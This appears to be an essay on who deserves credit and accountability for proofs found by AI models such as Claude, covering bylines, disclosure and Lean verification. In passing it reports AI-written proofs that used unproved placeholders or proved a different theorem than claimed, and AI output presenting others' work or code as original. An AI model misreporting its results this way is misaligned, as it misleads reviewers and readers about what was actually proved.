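The VP ≠ VNP paper was at least the third that Anthropic had released under Claude's name alone in under four months. The first, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026), was dated 10 August. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of this function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

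Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how this happened. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased model to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (other instances of the model working on parts of the problem). Two developed the key ideas, and 13 gave them ideas. Another 30 tried to find something new and failed, another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper.

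One subagent found the useful argument while working on a different question. Zeros off the line come in pairs. Leaving aside repeated zeros and small errors, suppose there are N zeros, with s on the line and p pairs off it, so that s + 2p = N. The subagent had a way of counting in which each zero on the line and each pair off it adds at most one to the total, and it could show that the total was at least 3N/4. That gives s + p ≥ 3N/4, so p is at most N/4 and s is at least N/2, which already beat the record. Sumner asked whether the model could do better, and a new subagent found a sharper inequality that gave two thirds.

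The single byline "Claude" covers all 60 subagents. In a human group, different people would have done these jobs, and they might have argued over whether the 30 who found nothing should be authors.

According to a footnote on the first page, Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians at Anthropic, studied the result, set it in context and "take responsibility for its communication". The acknowledgements add that Eric Easley, another employee, organised the Lean version, and that two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, read the manuscript. They also describe Sumner as "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author", which makes his absence from the byline odd, but the phrase is probably just generous. By Anthropic's account, most of his messages were variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself",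 and a supervisor who contributed only that and "can you do better?" wouldn't normally expect to be a co-author.

The footnote still makes this paper very different from the one on VP ≠ VNP. A reader with a question about the zeta zeros knows which two mathematicians to write to. An appendix describes the search and quotes some of the messages, and the human correspondents will supply the full transcript of the session, so anyone who suspects that Sumner did more than offer encouragement can check. The acknowledgements, though, assign any mistake to "the author", who is Claude.

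Number theorists don't seem to have minded the byline. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, James Maynard of Oxford says the AI seems to have made "a genuinely interesting mathematical contribution". His concern was whether Anthropic had credited the people whose results Claude built on, since AI models tend to present other people's mathematics as their own, and he praises the company's announcement for giving that credit.

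The closest precedent is Claude's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October. The hypothesis concerns 3SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles. Claude found an algorithm that, for any c above zero, takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Hundreds of papers had assumed that no such algorithm exists.

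*计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Claude is the paper's only author. In a provenance statement on the paper's page, Anthropic says that an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces). The zeta result took 31 million tokens, more than twice as many.

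The statement is useful because it gives readers a date and some idea of the effort involved, which a byline does not. But it covers only "the core algorithm", which leaves open who wrote the paper. Someone presumably chose the problem, so "no human input" probably means only that nobody supplied any mathematics.

As Anthropic kept using the byline, it named fewer people alongside it. In August, it named three employees in a footnote and thanked two outside experts. In October, according to 凤凰网, it published a provenance statement with no names. For VP ≠ VNP, Faisal mentions only unnamed researchers. Anthropic hasn't explained the change. It may have decided that Lean made the names unnecessary, or it may have had too many theorems coming out to find two mathematicians for each.

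### OpenAI as the author

The byline on OpenAI's own VP ≠ VNP paper is simply "OpenAI". The company attributes the work to an unnamed internal model, and 新智元 notes that readers can't tell whether it belongs to the GPT family. OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day as Anthropic. Самойлова's (2026) *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* again credits an internal OpenAI model with the proof.

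A company byline avoids any argument about whether a model can be an author. OpenAI is a legal entity, so it can also handle licences and conflicts of interest, though ICMJE would still want the names of responsible people.

Readers also learn less from the company's name about how the proof came about. A reader who saw only "OpenAI" would reasonably assume that some of its mathematicians had written the paper. "Claude · Anthropic" also names the company, and at least makes clear that a machine did the work.

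Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-written mathematics papers within a day because of a sign error. Whoever signs a paper should be willing to do this, but it doesn't depend on the byline, since Anthropic could withdraw a paper by Claude just as quickly. Novaknown also says that in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files, the theorem in the file wasn't the one that the paper claimed. If that count is right, a company's name on a paper is weak evidence that anybody there compared the two.

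The byline of OpenAI's VP ≠ VNP paper covers results that were checked to different degrees. The paper is 30 pages long and is accompanied by 440,000 lines of Lean. It proves a lower bound for circuits that compute the permanent exactly and for "border" circuits, which only have to approximate it as closely as one likes. According to 新智元, Lean checked the exact case, while the border case depends on the written argument. If that argument has a gap, no named person's reputation would suffer.

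A human may still be the author of record for the version that people read. OpenAI's proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis ran to more than 60 pages, and Shiva Kintali, an AI architect at Nvidia, quickly cut it to 22. 凤凰网 reports that he gave up the best possible logarithmic factors to keep the argument simple, and added worked examples to help others follow it. Kintali is that exposition's author in the ordinary sense, but he can credit only a company, OpenAI, for the idea behind it.

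### Levent Alpöge and Claude

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no usual byline because there is no paper. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released it only in Lean, as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. Alpöge announced the proof in his own name and said he had found it with Claude. A written version ran past 250,000 pages, and he thought it would be wrong to post something nobody could read.

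Other people have therefore had to decide how to credit the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, writes "Alpöge/Claude" and "Alpöge–Claude". The order is alphabetical, so it doesn't show who did more. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) writes that Alpöge says he has "gotten Anthropic models to" prove it. In this wording, the models did the proving and Alpöge was responsible for getting them to do it.

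Alpöge's account falls between these. He had an idea for combining two approaches in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the matching situation in the real problem. Near the end Claude was far ahead of him, and parts of the argument are in areas he says he hasn't mastered. His idea and steering were a substantial mathematical contribution, much more than Sumner's in August, and would make him an author under any normal convention.

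Readers also expect a mathematician who signs a proof to be able to answer questions about any step. Alpöge can explain the strategy and how the pieces came together, but for some steps he would still have to ask Claude, as would a reader of the VP ≠ VNP paper with access to the model. He has said that he intends to learn the argument and write it up properly.

Others have started to rewrite the proof, and their credits are even more mixed. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, which come from three competing companies. He says the guide doesn't prove everything, since it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that he still has to write up. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, "with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude", posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. That credit names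 Sernau and Claude but not the colleagues.

The people who checked the proof, at least, are easy to identify. Rubinstein reran the whole Lean proof on his university's computers, as Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Elliot Arledge did on theirs. Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run his check, but the result came from Lean's own checking program and a second one that other people had written independently, not from Claude.

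### Human authors who disclose AI's role

On the day that Anthropic and OpenAI posted their VP ≠ VNP papers, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees to ECCC, a preprint server for complexity theory. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had long wanted an algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. The best known algorithm was slower by a factor that grows with the network, but so slowly that it never passes 4 in practice. Scott Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent about two years on the problem.

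The byline lists three humans and no machine. Aaronson quotes their disclosure, in which they say that AI generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

The division of labour was nearly the same as in Claude's October paper, at least until the machine had an answer. Anthropic put Claude in the byline because it found the answer, whereas Khanna, Putterman and Song put themselves in theirs, having made sure that the machine's answer was right and that other people could understand it.

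Their disclosure is also more precise than either company's. They name the model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and say they ran it on a mixture of its "Ultra" and "Max" effort settings. Other researchers can use that model, so they could try to repeat the discovery, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with VP ≠ VNP.

The drawback is that citations leave out disclosures. In a few years, a textbook will probably refer to the algorithm of Khanna, Putterman and Song, and students will assume that these three people thought of it. They said openly in the paper that they didn't, but the textbook will give only their names. Zeilberger would have solved this by making the model the fourth author.

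The table gives the roles as the people and companies involved have described them.

| Case | Named author | Stated human role | Stated AI or computer role | Who checked the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss puzzle (2024) | Shalosh B. Ekhad and Doron Zeilberger | Zeilberger writes the code | Ran the symbolic computation | No separate check reported |
| Zeta zeros (August 2026) | Claude | Sumner posed the problem and guided the search; Furman and Alpöge took responsibility for communicating the result | Found and verified the argument | Furman and Alpöge; Conrey and Goldston read the manuscript; Lean |
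| Exponential Time Hypothesis (October 2026) | Claude | No input to the core algorithm | Found the core algorithm | Lean; independent checks still to come at release |
| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic (November 2026) | Claude · Anthropic | Helped to improve the presentation | Found the proof, wrote the paper and the Lean code | Lean; no human mathematician at release |
| VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI (November 2026) | OpenAI | None reported | An unnamed internal model did the work | Lean, for exact circuits only |
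| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | No paper; Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude | Alpöge set the direction and supplied early ideas | Supplied much of the later argument | Lean; Rubinstein, Sutherland and Arledge reran the checks |
| Minimum spanning trees (November 2026) | Khanna, Putterman and Song | Verified, simplified and clarified the argument | Generated the main ideas | The three authors |

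## Whether Claude should have the credit

Khanna, Putterman and Song put their own names on a paper whose main ideas came from a machine. On the same day, Anthropic put only a machine's name on *VP ≠ VNP over every field*. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have defended that choice in public, but the argument for it is short:

1. Credit for a paper belongs to whoever found its ideas and wrote it.
2. Claude found the ideas in the VP ≠ VNP paper and wrote it.
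3. Nobody else did enough of either to count as an author.

So Claude is the sole author. This argument depends on Anthropic's account of the work, and fails if a mathematician at the company quietly supplied the strategy. Even if the account is right, people can object that only a person can receive credit, or that the argument leaves out people who contributed a good deal.

### Guest authorship

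Another argument for crediting Claude is honesty. Guest authorship means naming an author who didn't do the work, usually because they are senior or their name will help the paper. Ghost authorship means leaving out someone who did. The two often go together, as when drug companies hired writers to draft articles and then found professors to sign them. Anthropic would have done something similar if it had named one of its mathematicians as the author instead of Claude, because readers would have believed that this person had settled Valiant's conjecture.

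The mathematician Giovanni Mongardi thinks the problem extends to anyone who signs a proof that an AI model found. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, reposted a comment in which Mongardi compares two people. One buys a finished paper, perhaps rewrites it, and learns what is in it. The other gives a language model a known question, works to understand the answer, and writes it up. Everyone condemns the buyer and some people accept the prompter, but Mongardi doesn't see how anyone could tell them apart. He concludes that nobody can claim authorship of a result in a world where AI proves results.

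The buyer hides where the paper came from, while Khanna, Putterman and Song told their readers, so they deceived nobody. But Mongardi has a point about credit, because the buyer and the prompter contributed equally little to finding the proof, and disclosure only lets readers know that.

The honesty argument gives Anthropic a good reason to leave out human names, but not to add Claude's. The company could have published the paper without a byline and explained in a note how the proof came about, which would have misled no one. To conclude that Claude is the author because no human wrote the paper, one must also think that a machine can have credit.

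### Credit as a record and as a reward

A byline records where a result came from. It also rewards mathematicians with jobs and the respect of colleagues, and the hope of these rewards helps keep someone working on one problem for ten years.

The byline "Claude" is an accurate record of who did the work if Anthropic's account is accurate. It achieves very little as a reward, because Claude has no career to advance and will work on a problem without being promised a byline. People who disagree about the byline may therefore agree on every fact about the proof and differ only on whether a byline is meant to record work or reward it.

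The clearest statement on the other side is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a set of commitments mathematicians wrote for their own profession. Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", it reserves credit and responsibility for human mathematicians and states that these "should not be given to automated systems". *End of Civilization News*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, reproduces two endorsements of the whole declaration. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, called it wonderful, and Kevin Buzzard called it well thought through. Scholze's reason was that mathematics aims at human understanding and needs a community of humans to thrive.

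The declaration adds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. That's true of the VP ≠ VNP paper, which relies on decades of human work, but it doesn't identify anyone who should be in the byline. If credit for this proof has to go to humans, it will go to people who didn't find it.

Philosophers who reject AI authors usually cite responsibility. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) considers AI tools that can carry out research independently, a harder case than the editors faced in 2023. He still concludes that these tools can't be authors, because no one can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. He also rejects calling them scientists. Someone who accepts this can still say that Claude found the proof, while denying that finding it is enough for authorship.

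*Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, makes the same distinction from an author's point of view. Mathematical tools have long made substantial contributions without becoming authors, and a tool doesn't become one just because it also contributes ideas and criticism. The writer used AI and kept sole authorship because the accountability "remains mine". That reasoning works well for a paper with a human author. Applied to VP ≠ VNP, it means that the paper has a contributor and no author, which is odd for a mathematics paper but isn't a contradiction, since the readings from an automatic weather station also have a source and no author.

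*From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) proposes treating credit and responsibility separately. It compares new mathematical work to the output of a studio, and argues that dividing contributors into authors and people to thank is too crude. It calls for at least five kinds of contribution, along with a record of which parts of a proof someone proposed informally, which parts a computer generated or checked, and which depended on systems that aren't public. Claude could then have full credit for the discovery and none of the responsibility. This seems better than arguing over the word "author", though it would need a form that people actually fill in, and Anthropic's one-sentence account of the VP ≠ VNP work lacks most of the information required.

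A more radical objection is that Claude's text isn't a contribution to mathematics at all. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (February 2026) argues that the contribution is whatever a mathematician produces while engaging with an AI-generated text, and that the text itself is "essentially sterile". On this view, the credit for VP ≠ VNP will go to whoever first makes sense of the proof.

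It can't be right to deny Claude credit just because nobody has understood the text yet. Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his manuscripts did little for mathematics until Joseph Liouville published them in 1846, but the theory is named after Galois. Someone could answer that Galois understood his work, whereas Claude only produced the symbols that a person with understanding would have written. Whether that is true of Claude is a hard question about minds. Mathematicians have never had to settle such a question before giving credit, because they could assume that anyone who proved a hard theorem had reasoned about it.

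*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) examines this assumption by imagining two papers with the same theorem and wording, one "AI-vegan" (written without any AI) and the other entirely AI-generated. The papers differ in how they relate to human mathematical practice. Readers normally presume that an author has wrestled with the argument, but not once they learn that a machine produced it. Anyone who thinks this difference matters has a reason to want it visible, and the byline is the most visible place to show it. Even people who wouldn't reward a machine might therefore prefer Claude's name there to a human's.

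### The people behind the proof

The third step of the argument, that nobody else did enough to be an author, leaves out a lot of people. Valiant posed the problem. Someone at Anthropic chose it, others built the software that ran the model, many more trained the model, and investors and customers paid for the computing.

Posing the problem may be the most important of these contributions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own whose proof was long but straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. By that measure, Valiant did much of the difficult work on VP ≠ VNP when he defined the two classes and saw that the permanent was the polynomial to study. Mathematicians already credit him for this, though, by calling the statement Valiant's conjecture. Posing a problem doesn't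 make someone an author of its solution, and Valiant wouldn't have been one if a graduate student had found the proof.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a human did it by hand. Credit then goes to what is left, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. In the VP ≠ VNP paper, almost nothing human is left except the choice of problem, which matters less because the problem has been famous since 1979. This result looks correct, and it supports Anthropic's decision not to name a human author. However, Guo's method is for measuring human merit and doesn't determine who should get credit for the subtracted part.

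The builders of the agent system have a stronger claim. In the run that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic, a team of Claude agents wrote statements, checked one another's work and proved the statements. Humans wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. But the agents worked inside a harness, the software that hands out tasks and collects results. Anthropic based it on Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. With a better harness, a model that would otherwise get lost after an hour can work for eleven days. Faisal's account of the VP ≠ VNP work doesn't mention what harness it used, if any.

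Some sciences list instrument builders as authors. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson has more than 5,000 authors, many of whom worked on the detectors. Mathematicians have never given authorship to the people who write their software. A harness is also a general tool that helps with any theorem. If its designers had tailored it to lower bounds in complexity theory, they would have a much better case for authorship.

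If training a model made someone an author of this proof, it would also make them an author of every cover letter Claude drafts, because the trainers' work went into everything Claude produces. The usual argument against listing them is that teachers don't become authors of their pupils' papers, but that comparison isn't quite fair to the trainers. A teacher helps a child who could already think, while Anthropic's staff built the whole system, partly so that it would be good at proving theorems. The word "Anthropic" after Claude's name recognizes them collectively, which is about as much as a byline can do.

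Publishers don't treat funding as authorship, and there is no reason to make an exception here. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch cites press reports that OpenAI spent around $15 million on solving a Millennium problem, one of a set of famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A foundation that gave a human mathematician that much would expect only an acknowledgement in the paper.

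### The works the paper cites

The VP ≠ VNP paper cites more than a hundred works and takes its main tools from some of them. This doesn't make their authors co-authors. Every mathematician builds on other people's theorems and credits them with citations, and Strassen wouldn't expect his name on every paper that uses his methods.

The debt does affect how much originality to credit to Claude, but a long bibliography is a poor guide to originality. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, spent an evening with a proof of it, one of OpenAI's October papers. In messages that appear in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), she complained that the citations were often irrelevant and confusing, and that the paper named earlier works without explaining why it could use them. A reader of such a paper can't easily separate the borrowed ideas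 from the new ones.

Claude had a similar problem in October. The number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, whom theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, said that someone had to reverse-engineer some examples Claude had found before people learned that the examples used work by Noam Elkies, some of it with Zev Klagsbrun. Although that case concerned other mathematics, anyone who wants to praise Claude for the idea behind VP ≠ VNP should first ask a specialist where the idea came from.

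People also borrow ideas without realizing it. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that someone can forget a conversation and later "independently" rediscover an idea they heard in it. He compares that person to a language model with the conversation in its training data. Unconscious borrowing therefore doesn't disqualify an author, but somebody should look for the sources. The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians who use AI to make a particular effort to find them, and to state openly when they can't. Anthropic is better placed than outsiders to search for Claude's sources, since it could check the training data for close matches.

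### Whether "Claude" names one contributor

A sole author is normally one person, but "Claude" is the name of many models, and Anthropic has used teams of agents on other proofs. If dozens of instances worked on VP ≠ VNP, some finding lemmas and others rejecting them, the byline may be more like a laboratory's name than a mathematician's.

Mathematicians have accepted a group as a single author before. Since the 1930s, a changing group of mostly French mathematicians has published textbooks under the name of a fictional author, Nicolas Bourbaki, and libraries shelve the books under that name. Instances of a single model have more in common than Bourbaki's members, because they run on the same parameters and differ only in the text they have been given. It seems reasonable to treat them as one contributor.

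The missing model version is a more serious defect. Claude models released five years from now may share little with this one except the name, so a list of "Claude's papers" could mix the work of very different systems. Anthropic could fix this by adding an internal code name and a date.

Even a precise name wouldn't explain how the proof came about. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts argues that a sentence like "GPT-6 pro was used to prove Lemma 1" distributes credit but doesn't describe a method. Mathematicians never needed methods sections, she says, because they all worked the same way: they read, took walks, talked at the whiteboard and had long showers. Now that there are other ways to work, she wants a section of about a page on how the authors used the model.

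### The byline as advertising

"Claude" is also the name of a product, so crediting it as an author can promote something its maker sells. A university also gets publicity when one of its mathematicians proves a famous theorem, but it doesn't sell access to the mathematician. Guo recommends that public disclosures describe what an AI tool did without advertising a particular brand. Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, reports a broader worry in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). He writes that optimists and pessimists alike fear that industry publicity, which the media often repeat uncritically, gives people a distorted picture of what mathematics is for.

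If Claude found the proof, naming it informs readers, even if it also advertises Claude. A byline of "OpenAI" would promote a company just as much and tell readers less. If the paper followed Guo's advice and said only that "an AI system found this proof", readers couldn't tell which system it was.

A better test for advertising is whether the company also names the machine when the work is bad. Huiberts discusses popso, a program for solving optimisation problems. Its creator, Marcin Polkowski, built it with Claude and announced it as written from scratch. Others found that it contained code from two existing programs, which Claude's comments showed it had used as a direct reference. Huiberts blames Polkowski, whom she calls the machine operator, and most people would surely agree. But if only the operator is at fault for popso, it's hard to argue that Claude earned the credit for VP ≠ VNP.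 Someone who sees a byline purely as a record should want Claude's name on both.

### A one-line prompt and a detailed plan

Suppose Anthropic's 70-page paper could have been produced, word for word, in either of two ways. In the first, an employee types "Prove that VP ≠ VNP" and does nothing more. In the second, a complexity theorist writes a twenty-page plan that explains how to adapt Strassen's tool, where to split the argument into two cases, and why a rank argument will handle one case and diagonalization the other. Claude then works out the details and writes the paper.

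Most people would say that the theorist is an author and the employee isn't. If they're right, nobody can tell who the author is by reading the paper, and the byline "Claude" would be right in one case and badly wrong in the other. This favours treating credit as a record of who did what, since that is the only difference between the cases.

Many cases fall in between. If the employee had added "try diagonalization", a journal would expect at most an acknowledgment, since any expert might have suggested it. They would have a claim to co-authorship if they had added how to make the diagonalization work. The line is just as vague when two humans write a paper together. Gasarch can imagine sharing the work on a project with an AI and not much wanting to figure out who did which part, just as with human co-authors today. He compares this to the forms for a science competition that ask his high-school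 students, "in 16 different ways", what they contributed.

Co-authors can leave it unclear who did what, because a joint byline doesn't indicate how the work was divided. But a sole byline implies that everyone else's contribution was too small to merit authorship, so Anthropic owes readers more detail about the contributions if the byline is "Claude" than if it were "Alpöge and Claude".

### The same model with an outside user

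Suppose Anthropic had released the model, and a graduate student with a subscription had typed the same one-line prompt and received the same 70 pages. Claude would have contributed exactly what Anthropic says it contributed to the mathematics in November. By the argument for the byline, the paper should still name Claude as its sole author and acknowledge the student for writing the prompt.

That is very unlikely to happen. Khanna, Putterman and Song were outside users of OpenAI's model, and the names on their paper are theirs. They carefully verified the argument and then simplified it, which the imaginary student hasn't done. If the student spent a month doing the same, most people would see the student as the author, even though the origin of the ideas wouldn't have changed. Gasarch imagines nearly the same case, in which he asks an AI to prove P ≠ NP, rewrites the proof so that people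 can read it, and sends it to STOC with an honest statement that his contribution was mostly exposition. He asks whether the conference should accept it and whether the use of AI should count against him, but doesn't answer.

In practice, the byline depends a lot on who controls the manuscript. A company that runs its own model lists the model or itself as the author, while other people who run the model list themselves. Neither practice follows from a principle about who found the mathematics, and a historian who took these bylines at face value would conclude that machines made discoveries only at the companies that built them.

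There is a practical argument for letting the student sign. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a report on AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, warns that researchers who expect less credit for work with substantial AI help may stop disclosing it, especially early in their careers. It also argues that the value of a verified theorem shouldn't depend on whether someone found it with a pencil or an AI system. Both points are sensible, but they don't settle who deserves the credit. Someone who typed the prompt deserves much less than someone who spent five years on the theorem, even if the theorem is just as valuable. If students would hide the machine's role to keep their credit, that is a good reason to reward honest disclosure and good exposition, but a poor reason to treat the student as the discoverer.

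### Responses to the mathematics

Fortnow and Aaronson both wrote about the theorem on 24 November, the day after its release. Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year "for now". Aaronson expected many people to deny that an AI could have proved it and to seize on any small mismatch between the paper and the Lean code. Both described the proof as Anthropic's.

The fiercest arguments had come seven weeks earlier, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich said that for a human it would have been "an instant Fields Medal". His remark opens a New York Times report, which The Straits Times also ran as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Kontorovich accepted that the mathematics was good enough for the medal and assumed that a machine doesn't get one.

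In a statement on 7 October, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejected OpenAI's assertion that the release advanced the subject. It said that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work and that OpenAI had ignored the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which opened its first statement by saying that AI companies shouldn't test advanced problems on internal models. The association called the release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, published AHM's statement on his blog as a guest post.

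The statement is about how OpenAI chose its problems and published its results, and doesn't mention authorship. Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP reports a single result, so the complaint about volume doesn't apply to it. The complaint about testing advanced problems on internal models does apply, and would no matter who was listed as the author.

Aaronson took nearly the opposite view in *The Mathocalypse*, also dated 7 October. He wrote that the day of the release was surely one of the biggest in mathematical history, however anyone felt about it, and listed a dozen results that could each have been the result of the year in some area. He wrote that OpenAI had released them on the recommendation of its advisory group, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. This is consistent with AHM's account if the group opposed running such tests but thought existing results should be public.

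Aaronson's family had fewer doubts about who deserved the credit. His nine-year-old son taunted Aaronson's wife, Moshkovitz, that "a robot" had solved the problem she had worked on her whole career. She wrote that there was a lot to learn from "the aliens", and neither of them attributed the proof to OpenAI.

Later that month, Juhász argued that excluding AI from certain problems to preserve a familiar kind of human work would be a form of Luddism. He compared it to a coachman insisting, when the first cars arrived, that the point of travel was the journey. He thinks people can still value a human proof as a human achievement, the way they value handcrafted goods. On that view, Claude could get credit for finding a theorem, and a later human proof would still have value.

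In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (4 December 2026), Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, reached a similar position from the other direction. He writes that theorems matter because people assign value to them, and that mathematicians are entitled to revise those values now that machines can produce proofs easily. If someone invented alchemy at noon and the price of gold had collapsed by dinner, he says, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts. If he is right, mathematicians could concede that Claude proved VP ≠ VNP and still decide how much to admire a proof.

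According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Tao had already argued in an August lecture text that a proof no human can properly explain "should be viewed as incomplete", even if a computer has verified it, and that authors shouldn't publish results unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on them. By this standard, the VP ≠ VNP paper was unfinished when Anthropic posted it, and the people who learn to explain it will share the credit for completing it.

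### Responses to the byline

The byline drew much less reaction. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, remarked on Claude's sole authorship, and journalists such as Faisal reported it. No mathematician, computer scientist or philosopher seems to have published an argument for or against it in the paper's first twelve days. Pennock's article, which went online in September, and the older Leiden Declaration both predate the paper, so they can be applied to the case but don't discuss it.

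Aaronson's post of 24 November covers the VP ≠ VNP paper, which credits Claude as sole author, and then quotes the disclosure by Khanna, Putterman and Song, three humans who were credited for a machine's ideas. He doesn't compare the two cases, though the post gave him an obvious occasion to. Specialists had a surprising theorem to understand that week, and the byline may no longer have been news, since Anthropic had already released at least two papers under Claude's name.

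## Who answers for a proof with no human author

People who credit Claude with *VP ≠ VNP over every field* may still want to know who will answer for it. ICMJE treats accountability as one promise that every author makes, but it covers at least five responsibilities: vouching for the result, crediting earlier work, answering questions, issuing corrections, and facing sanctions if something is badly wrong. A human author normally takes on all five. For this paper, Lean's check of the proof provides most of the assurance that the result is correct, and Claude wrote the whole paper, including the citations. Anthropic controls the files, but nobody has promised to do the rest.

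### Checking the proof by machine

Three programs check the Lean code that Anthropic posted with the paper: Lean's kernel, Comparator and nanoda.

Most of Lean is a large system that helps people and AI models write proofs, and like any large program it can have bugs. When a proof is complete, this system passes a fully written-out version to the kernel, a much smaller program that checks every step again. As long as the kernel works properly, a bug elsewhere in Lean can't get a false proof accepted.

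A Lean proof can compile and still rely on something nobody has proved, because Lean accepts a placeholder for steps the author means to fill in later. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 44 AI-written proofs that had all compiled. The audit rejected 19 of them for using the placeholder. The usual safeguard is to list everything a proof assumes. An ordinary Lean proof assumes only three standard axioms.

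Comparator addresses a different problem: a long project may contain a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Someone first writes a short reference file with the definitions and the theorem but no proof. Comparator then checks that the project proves exactly that theorem, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions. A reader who trusts Comparator can read only the reference file and skip most of the 73,000 lines.

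nanoda is a second kernel, which its developers wrote independently of Lean's and in another programming language, Rust. It guards against bugs in Lean's own kernel. That is a real concern, because Kevin Buzzard mentions on Xena that Lean has had a "soundness bug", the kind that could let a false proof through. To get past both programs, a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each. Running nanoda is also fairly cheap. Andrew Sutherland ran it on the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it took under 28 minutes.

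None of these programs can check whether the reference file has the same meaning as the paper. Anthropic says in the README, the repository's introductory file, that only AI readers had judged this. This was easier to establish for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that Comparator matched Claude's theorem against the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts check. Comparator could have used a definition of VNP in the same way if experts had already written one there.

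### A mistake that Lean would accept

Computational Complexity defines VP so that the degree of its polynomials (the highest total power in any term) is at most a fixed power of n, and VNP inherits this limit. Suppose Claude had included the limit in its Lean definition of VP but left it out of VNP. A reader of the reference file would be looking for this kind of discrepancy.

The family fₙ = x^(2ⁿ) has only one variable, and a small circuit can compute it by starting with x and squaring n times. But its degree is 2ⁿ, which exceeds a billion at n = 30 and eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, so the family isn't in VP.

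It would be in the faulty version of VNP, though. Members of VNP are sums over switches that are 0 or 1, so take a single switch e and let

gₙ(x, e) = e · x^(2ⁿ).

The sum has two terms. Setting e to 0 gives 0, and setting it to 1 gives x^(2ⁿ), so the total is fₙ. A circuit can compute gₙ in n + 1 multiplications, so gₙ qualifies when the limit on degree is missing.

With that omission, VP and VNP as formalized would differ, and the proof would fit in a paragraph. Lean's kernel and nanoda would accept it, and so would Comparator if the reference file had the same omission, but the proof would not settle Valiant's conjecture.

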